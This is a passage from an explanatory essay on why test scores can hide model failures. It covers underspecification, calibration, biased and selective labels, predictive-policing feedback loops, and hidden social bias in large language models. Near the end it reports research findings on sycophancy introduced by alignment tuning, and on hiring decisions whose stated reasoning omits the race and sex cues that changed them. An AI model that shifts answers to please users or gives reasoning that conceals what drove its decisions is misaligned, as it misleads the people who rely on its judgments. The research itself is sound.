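In the two-hospital example, the biased model scores higher on the test than the sound one. In other cases, the two often score the same. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with nearly equal risk on *P*. If *r* is the lowest risk that any available model can reach, these models are those with *R(f; P) ≤ r + ε* for some small *ε*. Some may rely on the intended features and others on shortcuts. Which one the developers get may depend on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the model's initial weights.

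The researchers tested this by training the same model repeatedly and changing only those random numbers. Fifty copies of a standard image network averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary pictures were not reliably the best on damaged ones.

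They did the same with a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies, which differed only in the random start of their final training stage, varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The unfamiliar camera supplied only 287 images, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference. Two of the copies gave almost equally accurate probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their accuracy clearly differed for the fifth. In a similar experiment with a skin-disease classifier, accuracy on some skin types varied between copies, but chance could explain most of this variation.

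The researchers also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured the correlation between each version's associations of gender with occupation and the actual share of women in those occupations in the United States. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A company comparing the versions by test score would have had almost no basis for choosing among them, though they differed considerably in how much they relied on gender.

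Removing a shortcut like the ink marks lowers the test score if the shortcut carries information that is otherwise missing. When a procedure is underspecified, however, a sound model with an equally good score may already exist, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers can steer training towards it with little or no loss in score. Developers first need a test that distinguishes between the models, and a random sample from *P* does not provide one.

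### Confidence scores

Developers check a model's confidence scores by measuring calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Developers normally measure calibration on held-out data, so the result has the same limitation as the accuracy score.

Suppose the scanner model gives each patient at hospital A a 90% probability of being ill and each patient at hospital B a 10% probability. Exactly 90% of A's patients and 10% of B's are ill, so the model is perfectly calibrated, both overall and within each hospital, even though it cannot tell ill patients from healthy ones at either hospital. At the third hospital, it still gives every patient a 90% probability, but only 30% are ill.

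Missing data can also produce confident errors, even without a deliberate shortcut in the dataset. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", from some of the subtypes in each. They then tested the networks on subtypes left out of the training data. On the largest dataset, a standard network's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Accuracy fell much further than confidence for all five types of network. The drop in accuracy was smaller, between 7 and 13 percentage points, on a dataset of plants and animals that covered each category densely.

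Su and colleagues also damaged familiar pictures with blur, noise and similar effects until accuracy fell as much as it had on the new subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the damaged pictures, compared with 9.9 on the new subtypes. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar breed looks more like the training pictures than a blurred photograph of a familiar one does. These results partly support Suresh and Guttag's expectation that models become less certain where they have few examples, but confidence fell far less than accuracy in these experiments.

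Adjusting the confidence scores on familiar subtypes reduced the gap but did not close it. The scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and rescaling cannot fix this because it barely changes their order. The networks in the main experiments were trained from scratch. Starting from a network already trained on other pictures reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

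Some researchers have tried to use a model's confidence to predict its accuracy in a new setting where nobody has yet recorded the right answers. One method compares average confidence on the new cases with average confidence on held-out data, and uses the difference to estimate how far accuracy has fallen. This method would fail on the scanner model, because the model's confidence is 90% at every hospital and the predicted fall is therefore zero. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten prediction methods, several of them based on confidence, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most worked well on artificially damaged pictures, which researchers had usually used to test them, but generally failed on natural changes such as a new location or a different group of people.

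### Does a good score predict performance on new data?

There is a serious objection to this argument. If models often scored well by using shortcuts, those with the best test scores should frequently do worse than others on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in most of the cases they studied. Their experiments involved more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. After a rescaling that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line.

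The fit was very tight for some datasets. On a measure where 1 means every point lies exactly on the line, it was 0.996 for a newly collected version of ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Models generally did worse on the new data, but those that did better on familiar data usually still did better on the new data.

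Medical studies also report systems that lost little accuracy on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies published between 2022 and 2025. A system that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans had an AUC of 0.91 at its own hospital and 0.90 on outside data. A prostate cancer system fell from 0.95 to 0.91. A system for detecting multiple sclerosis reached 0.933 on outside data with artificially generated images added to its training set, but only 0.836 without them. Six studies are too few to show what is typical, but they do show that a large drop is not inevitable.

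Miller and colleagues reported exceptions themselves. The most relevant is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples in which a model must find breast cancer. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the researchers tested the models on samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on samples from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained after the researchers averaged each type of model over ten training runs.

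Later papers found that the relation can reverse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) showed that improving a model on familiar data can eventually make it worse on new data. Researchers who keep only the models with the best scores on familiar data will then discard the ones that work best on new data, and will never see the reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identified one cause, which is wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and those features can then cause errors when the data change. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) found that ordinary measures on familiar data only weakly predicted how useful a network would be for classifying new kinds of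 object. This task is harder than recognising the same objects in new settings, so the result is weaker evidence against Miller and colleagues.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT (2025) offered a more general reply in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They argued that the straight line may appear only because researchers average over all the new data. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data had a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 of the new images (77%), the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with better scores on familiar data tended to do worse on those images.

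Both correlations can hold at once. Suppose one model is more accurate than another on familiar data. On the new data, its accuracy is one percentage point lower on 77% of the images but ten points higher on the rest, so its overall accuracy is still about 1.5 points higher.

To find such subsets, the researchers recorded which new images each model classified correctly. A program called OODSelect then searched for a subset of a chosen size with the lowest possible correlation. The table gives, for each dataset, the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3.

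| Task | New images or texts | Largest subset with reversed relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

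A search through thousands of images might find a negative correlation by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one set of models and calculating the correlation with another. The result also held, though less strongly, when the two sets contained different types of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images were not merely the hard ones. The chest X-ray subsets also had some medical meaning, since models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or certain conditions of the lung lining.

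These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but the size of the practical harm is less clear. A correlation of −0.60 means that better-scoring models tended to do worse on the subset, but it doesn't measure how many more patients they got wrong. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. That is possible, but a negative correlation is not enough to show it. In their abstract in the conference proceedings, Salaudeen and colleagues write more cautiously that the usual positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging.

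Miller's group and the MIT group largely address different questions. A developer who wants the best average accuracy on new but broadly similar data has good reason to start with the model that scores best on familiar data. A patient with a disease of the lung lining needs to know how well the model does on similar patients, which neither average measures.

New data can also share the old bias. DeGrave and colleagues warn that external data alone cannot rule out shortcuts, because a cue may work at more than one hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled with the condition therefore show a tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Such a network could do well on X-rays from hospitals around the world and still miss a collapsed lung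 in an emergency patient who has not yet been treated.

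## What happens when the recorded answers are themselves wrong?

If the labels are biased, developers test a model against answers that contain the same errors the model has learned. A biased sample is easier to detect. The scanner model in the earlier example fails at a third hospital, and its developers can see this as long as the diagnoses recorded there are correct. But if doctors everywhere tend to miss a disease in one group of patients, a model that also misses it will score well at every hospital.

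### Biased labels and random mistakes

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, but doctors have recorded 100 of them, all the ill members of one group, as healthy. A model that learns to reproduce the records perfectly scores 100% when tested against them, but it is right about only 900 patients and misses every ill member of that group. A model that diagnosed everyone correctly would disagree with the records about those 100 patients and score 90%, so a developer who compared the two scores would choose the wrong model.

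Suppose the doctors make just as many mistakes, but at random, so that 10% of the labels are wrong. No model can predict which labels in the held-out set are wrong, so even a perfect one scores about 90%. The missing 10% gives developers a reason to look for a cause. They could ask a second doctor to relabel some of the cases, and the disagreements would reveal the mistakes. But if the labels are biased, a second doctor with the same habits will repeat the first doctor's errors.

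| Model | True accuracy | Score on randomly wrong labels | Score on biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses everyone correctly | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Misses the ill members of one group | 90% | 82% | 100% |

Random mistakes lower both scores but leave the better model ahead. If each label is wrong with probability *ε*, whatever the case, a model with a true error rate of *R* has a measured error rate of

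*(1 − ε)R + ε(1 − R) = ε + (1 − 2ε)R*

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, this rises with *R*, so on a large enough test set the model with fewer real errors still gets the better score. With biased labels, the model with more real errors can get the better score, as it does in the example.

The records in the example show no illness in the group, just as they would if the group were healthy. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) therefore calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". Investigators need information from outside the labels, such as expert knowledge, a specially designed study or a different measure of the same illness.

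### Medical cost as a proxy for medical need

A different measure of illness exposed racial bias in a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The program calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for extra care and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

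The program was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but its label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. It predicted that cost well for both Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A check for racial bias that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost no bias.

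The researchers could also compare patients' health because they had their medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Diagnoses also depend on access to a doctor, so the count of illnesses may understate the gap.

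Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to research on distrust between Black patients and the health system. Because less was spent on equally sick Black patients, a model that predicted cost accurately had to underestimate their needs.

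To estimate the effect on the care programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

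| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who judged these models by how well they found expensive patients would choose the first, which selected the fewest Black patients. The industry usually judged models this way. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used programs, including this one, it measured how accurately they predicted cost.

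The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The repair was simple once someone had compared the scores with a measure of health. Replacing the label with an index that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no other change to the training process.

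### Decisions that hide the outcome

Every patient at least had a cost label, but a bank has no repayment record for the applicants it refuses. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem.

Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 600 default. A new model would also approve 600 of the same 1,000. The officers approved 500 of the model's choices, and 30 of those defaulted. They refused the other 100, so nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. The model's default rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all 100 would have repaid, to about 22%, if none would have. The officers' rate of 10% falls within that range, so the bank cannot tell whether the model is better or worse.

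D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem as a graduate student consulting for a small-loan company. He could check the repayment record when the model was stricter than the loan officers, but when it was more lenient, no loan had been made and there was no record to check. The company could therefore measure the losses a new model would prevent, but not how many reliable borrowers the old system had turned away.

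Developers might fill the gap by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar records. This assumption can fail when loan officers know things that aren't in the data. If they approve people with no credit history only after a reassuring interview, and nobody records the interview, then most people in the data with no credit history will be good borrowers. A model trained on these data may learn to treat a missing credit history as safe and approve people whom the officers would have turned down after an interview.

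Some medical datasets record untested patients as healthy, so a missing outcome can become a wrong one. If doctors test one group less often, more of its ill members are wrongly labeled healthy, as in the example of the 1,000 patients.

### Remedies for selective labels

Some decision-makers are more lenient than others, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this difference to compare a model with the stricter ones, a method it calls contraction. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80, and the court assigns cases more or less at random, so both see similar people. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and the researchers remove the ten riskiest. They then compare offending among the remaining 80 with offending among the 80 whom the strict judge released. Everyone in both groups was released, so the outcomes needed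 for the comparison are on record.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the near-random assignment of bail cases to judges in this way. In one simulation, an algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

Contraction can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter, so it can't show what would happen if courts released defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* describes a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone, whose cases would show the misconduct rate among all defendants. Without such a judge, researchers have to estimate that rate from how misconduct varies between stricter and more lenient judges.

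Another remedy is to randomise the advice instead of the decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between requiring cash bail and releasing a person on a signed promise to return. The judge saw a computer-generated recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and decided another 943 without one.

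Nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, but a comparison of the two groups does not require this. Let *N* be the number of people in a group who would cause no trouble if released without bail. Then

*unnecessary bail decisions = N − people released without bail who caused no trouble*

Because the court assigned cases at random, *N* should be about the same in two groups of equal size. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes *N*, and the court knows the remaining terms. The method therefore measures whether the advice reduced mistakes, even though the total in either group stays unknown.

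The judge agreed with the tool's recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing them, but made mistakes at the same rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how the tool would have done alone, because it never decided a case. The range was narrow enough to show that the tool would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly by requiring bail unnecessarily. Kleinberg and colleagues found a more favourable result, but the two findings don't conflict, because they tested a machine-learning model and the Wisconsin tool was a fixed formula based on age and criminal history.

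A lender can more directly approve some applicants at random. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, notes that the most common practice is to update a model using only the people it accepts. If such a model wrongly rejects all applicants from one trade, it will never receive the evidence that would correct it. The bank in the example could instead lend to 40 of its 400 rejected applicants, chosen at random. If eight defaulted, the bank would bear the losses on those loans, but it could estimate a default rate of 20% for the whole rejected group, with a standard error of about six percentage points. A court could hardly use this method, because it would have to release dangerous defendants at random.

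Where random approval is impossible and even lenient decision-makers always refuse a certain kind of case, there are no outcomes for those cases to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the experts' decision as the missing label when they consistently agree. This is reasonable if their agreement comes from expertise, but if it comes from a shared prejudice, the model is trained to treat that prejudice as fact.

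### Annotators who miss rare cases

Shared habits also affect people whose only job is to supply labels. People looking for something rare, such as a tumour on a scan or a weapon in a suitcase, miss it more often than they would if it were common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Developers often have several people label each example and take the majority answer, which removes many individual mistakes but works less well when the labellers tend to make the same ones.

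If three annotators each recognise a diseased cell with probability *p*, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

When three people label an item independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time if each person is right 80% of the time, but only about 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports this reversal in data from students who classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes missed even more, and the miss rate rose as the researchers combined more votes.

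They then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Of the cells that needed labels, 20% were cancerous. The app mixed in other cells and told users the right answers for those, and the researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of them were cancerous. Some users answered yes or no, while others gave a probability. The researchers combined nine answers per image and trained image networks on the results.

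When users gave yes-or-no answers and 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, individual users missed between 35% and 40% of the cancerous cells, and the combined labels missed 28%. The networks trained on those labels missed 24%. Epping and colleagues infer that models "may not fully inherit" the bias of the people who labelled their data. The networks may have missed fewer cells because users labelled similar ones correctly, so part of the error behaved like random noise, which a network can average out. But the improvement was small, and networks trained on probabilities that the researchers had adjusted separately for each user missed no fewer cells than their labels did. The networks' confidence scores were also less accurate than the labels in every version of the experiment.

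Changing the feedback to 50% cancerous cells reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. Among the users whose feedback stayed at 20%, misses were lowest when the researchers asked for probabilities and adjusted both each user's answers and the combined answers. They worked out the adjustment from cells whose true type they already knew. The resulting labels missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

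All these comparisons relied on knowing the true type of every cell. A company that had only the users' labels would have tested its network against answers that missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Whenever the network recognised a cancerous cell that the users had missed, the test would have counted that as a mistake.

### Feedback loops

Label errors can grow when a system's decisions determine which data it learns from next. Police forces have used software that predicts, from records of past incidents, where crime will occur. Officers go to the predicted locations and record the crimes they find there, and those records become data for the next prediction.

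*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as drawing balls from an urn. Red balls stand for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The aim is for each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

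Suppose that a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. A should then get about 47.6% of the patrols. If *x* is A's current share of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

*0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))*

When *x* is 50%, the formula gives 47.6%, which is the right answer. But the new balls pull *x* down, and by the time it reaches 47.6%, A's share of new balls is only 45.2%. The formula gives less than *x* for every *x* between 0 and 1, so A's share keeps falling, and in the long run all the patrols go to B. If the two crime rates are equal, the shares settle at a level that depends on the starting balls and on chance, and the system never detects that the rates are equal.

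Reports from residents restrain the loop because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose that the crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, so A should get a third of the patrols. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derived gives these long-run results:

| Weight given to crimes found by patrols | Weight given to residents' reports | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
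| 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 26.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the software gives some weight to residents' reports, the split of patrols settles instead of running away, but at the wrong level. The error is small if reports carry most of the weight or the crime rates are similar. With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, for example, A gets 46.4% of the patrols instead of the correct 47.6%. But as Ensign and colleagues point out, police have most reason to use such software when crime rates differ, and the error is larger then.

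They also proposed a correction that leaves the software unchanged. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police discard 90% of the incidents patrols discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. This keeps incidents from 9% of all patrols in each neighbourhood (90% × 10% in A and 10% × 90% in B), so any remaining difference reflects the crime rates. The researchers tested this on PredPol, a commercial program, in simulations based on data from Oakland, California. Without the correction, its predictions varied wildly between runs and did not approach the right split. The corrected predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around that split.

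The correction assumes that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate in both neighbourhoods. If people in one neighbourhood are less likely to call the police, discarding some of the patrols' records doesn't make up for the missing calls, and the software will still underestimate crime there.

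## Why is bias harder to see in large language models?

Large language models learn from more text than anyone can read, and they answer in fluent prose that can make a biased decision look reasonable. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, mostly from the web. They then train it on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive remarks.

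Accurate predictions on held-out text are not evidence that a model is free of stereotypes, because that text contains the same stereotypes as the training text. Companies then use the model for tasks such as screening job applicants, but the pretraining text contains no correct answers for testing it on those tasks.

### Text that nobody can read in full

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied small open models whose developers publish the training text and copies of the model saved during training. Even so, they examined only a sample of the text. For the Pythia models, the sample contained about 21 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take someone about 120 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

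The researchers counted words instead. Each item in their tests is a pair of sentences, such as one that calls the people of Italy lazy and one that calls them diligent. They measured how strongly the training text links "Italy" to each adjective, using pointwise mutual information:

*PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]*

Here *p(a)* and *p(b)* are the frequencies of the two words, and *p(a, b)* is how often they occur together. The result is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if more often.

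The models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly when the text linked a group more strongly to the stereotyped word. This relation was absent in untrained models but statistically significant from training step 2,000 onwards. In the smallest version of OLMo 2, stereotyped choices rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language.

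Word counts can therefore suggest which stereotypes a model will learn, but the effects of changing the data are harder to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different collections of text. Leaving out Reddit moved gender scores closer to neutral on both stereotype tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. On one test, a model trained on a three-to-one mixture of two collections preferred the stereotyped sentence 63.5% of the time, more often than models trained on either collection alone (61.0% and 61.9%).

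Chance may explain part of this difference. The researchers compared ten copies of a smaller model that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and the copies' scores on the same test had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On the other test, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied much more, by up to 19 points between copies.

### Direct questions and indirect tests

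A model can describe a group favourably when a user asks about it and still treat members of that group worse. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), using African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. In prompts that never mentioned race, they gave models a sentence such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or its standard English equivalent, and measured the probability the models assigned to various adjectives describing the speaker.

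The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

Dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides cases this way, but dialect could also influence a hiring system that reads applicants' social media posts.

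Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar gap without using dialect. On an existing bias test, GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information for 98% of the ambiguous questions. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with groups. They gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group names beside each. In a typical answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The bias score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

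*5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43*

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every word follows the stereotype.

A model's word associations may not affect its decisions, so Bai and colleagues also asked models to match two invented candidates, one Black and one white, with an executive job and a secretarial job. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, they found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in each test, though the bias was weaker in the decision test. Some of the strongest associations involved the words "black" and "white", which also have meanings unrelated to race. The effect was smaller with African names but did not disappear.

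The format of a test can also hide bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English. The models generally rated that tweet less favourably even when they saw each tweet alone, and the gap usually grew when they saw both together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger when the tweets were shown together. An employer who tested a model on single applications and then used it to rank applicants could underestimate the bias.

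Naming the dialect in these side-by-side comparisons increased the bias in two of the three models, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found favourable adjectives when they named the group. The results may differ because developers trained models more thoroughly against insulting groups of people than against insulting dialects.

### Does later training remove a bias or hide it?

Most of the evidence suggests that later training changes what a model openly says about a group more than it changes the underlying associations. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, it moved only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI may also have changed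 other things between the two models.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that open racism is easier to remove than prejudice against a dialect because people recognise it. Developers filter open racism out of the training text, and human feedback discourages it. Developers have no comparable filter for dialect prejudice, and few test for it.

Open models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can examine the same model before and after later training. Yahia and colleagues found that overall stereotype scores stayed stable in the OLMo 2 models. In three model families, they also added noise to the word that names the group, then restored the model's original internal values at one position at a time to see where the stereotyped preference came back. The pattern was largely the same before and after later training. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports a similar result for politics in Llama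 3.1 8B, where partisan patterns remained inside the model even though its answers were more neutral.

The tools used in later training can be biased too. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the main model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models keep value biases from their own pretraining, even when researchers vary the source and amount of preference data. Pretraining can also have good effects. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining text included positive discussion of AI still behaved better than others after identical later training.

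Training after pretraining also creates or strengthens some biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied models that change an answer because of a cue in the prompt, such as an answer the user suggests. Models that had only been pretrained almost never did this, but their instruction-trained versions did. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that later training increased bias on word association tasks. When a prompt was ambiguous, the trained models did not represent race in their early layers, which probably left their safeguards inactive. Making the models represent race more strongly reduced the bias.

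Reasoning before answering helps in some cases, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested newer commercial models than the other studies, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. They conclude that models resist stereotypes when a test is obvious and repeat them when it is not, but their figures don't fit this well. When asked to choose directly between groups, the seven models refused 16% of the time, and 98% of their answers followed the stereotype. When asked to complete sentences, a less obvious test, they refused 10% of the time, and about 82% of their answers followed the stereotype.

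When asked to fill in blanks about caste, the models refused 8.7% of prompts with a negative description, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with a positive one, such as "pure". A test that looks only for insults would miss the positive stereotypes. These figures may not apply to the more capable models released since the study.

### Realistic hiring prompts

Earlier tests suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether this held for more realistic prompts. They gave models real IT résumés, changed the names to signal race and sex, and included an instruction against bias. With short, generic prompts, four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families selected Black and white candidates for interviews at rates within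 two percentage points of each other.

The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they gave yes-or-no answers without reasoning. Any bias that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages that praised diversity from one company's description made little difference.

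Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test one prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding a sentence.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 chose to interview Black candidates and women 10% to 11% more often than white candidates and men. Changing only the demographic signal reversed its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not mention race or sex for any of them.

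Removing names does not necessarily solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous résumés. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

They then tried removing the information about race and sex inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, or vector, *v*. The researchers found the direction *u* that best separated the average vectors for two groups, such as Black and white people, and calculated the midpoint *b* between those averages along it. They then replaced *v* with

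*v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u*

where *⟨v, u⟩* is the position of *v* along that direction. This moves every candidate to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in all the settings tested, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The directions came from separate, artificial examples, yet the method also reduced the bias in the college experiment. This suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

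### Biases missing from the stated reasoning

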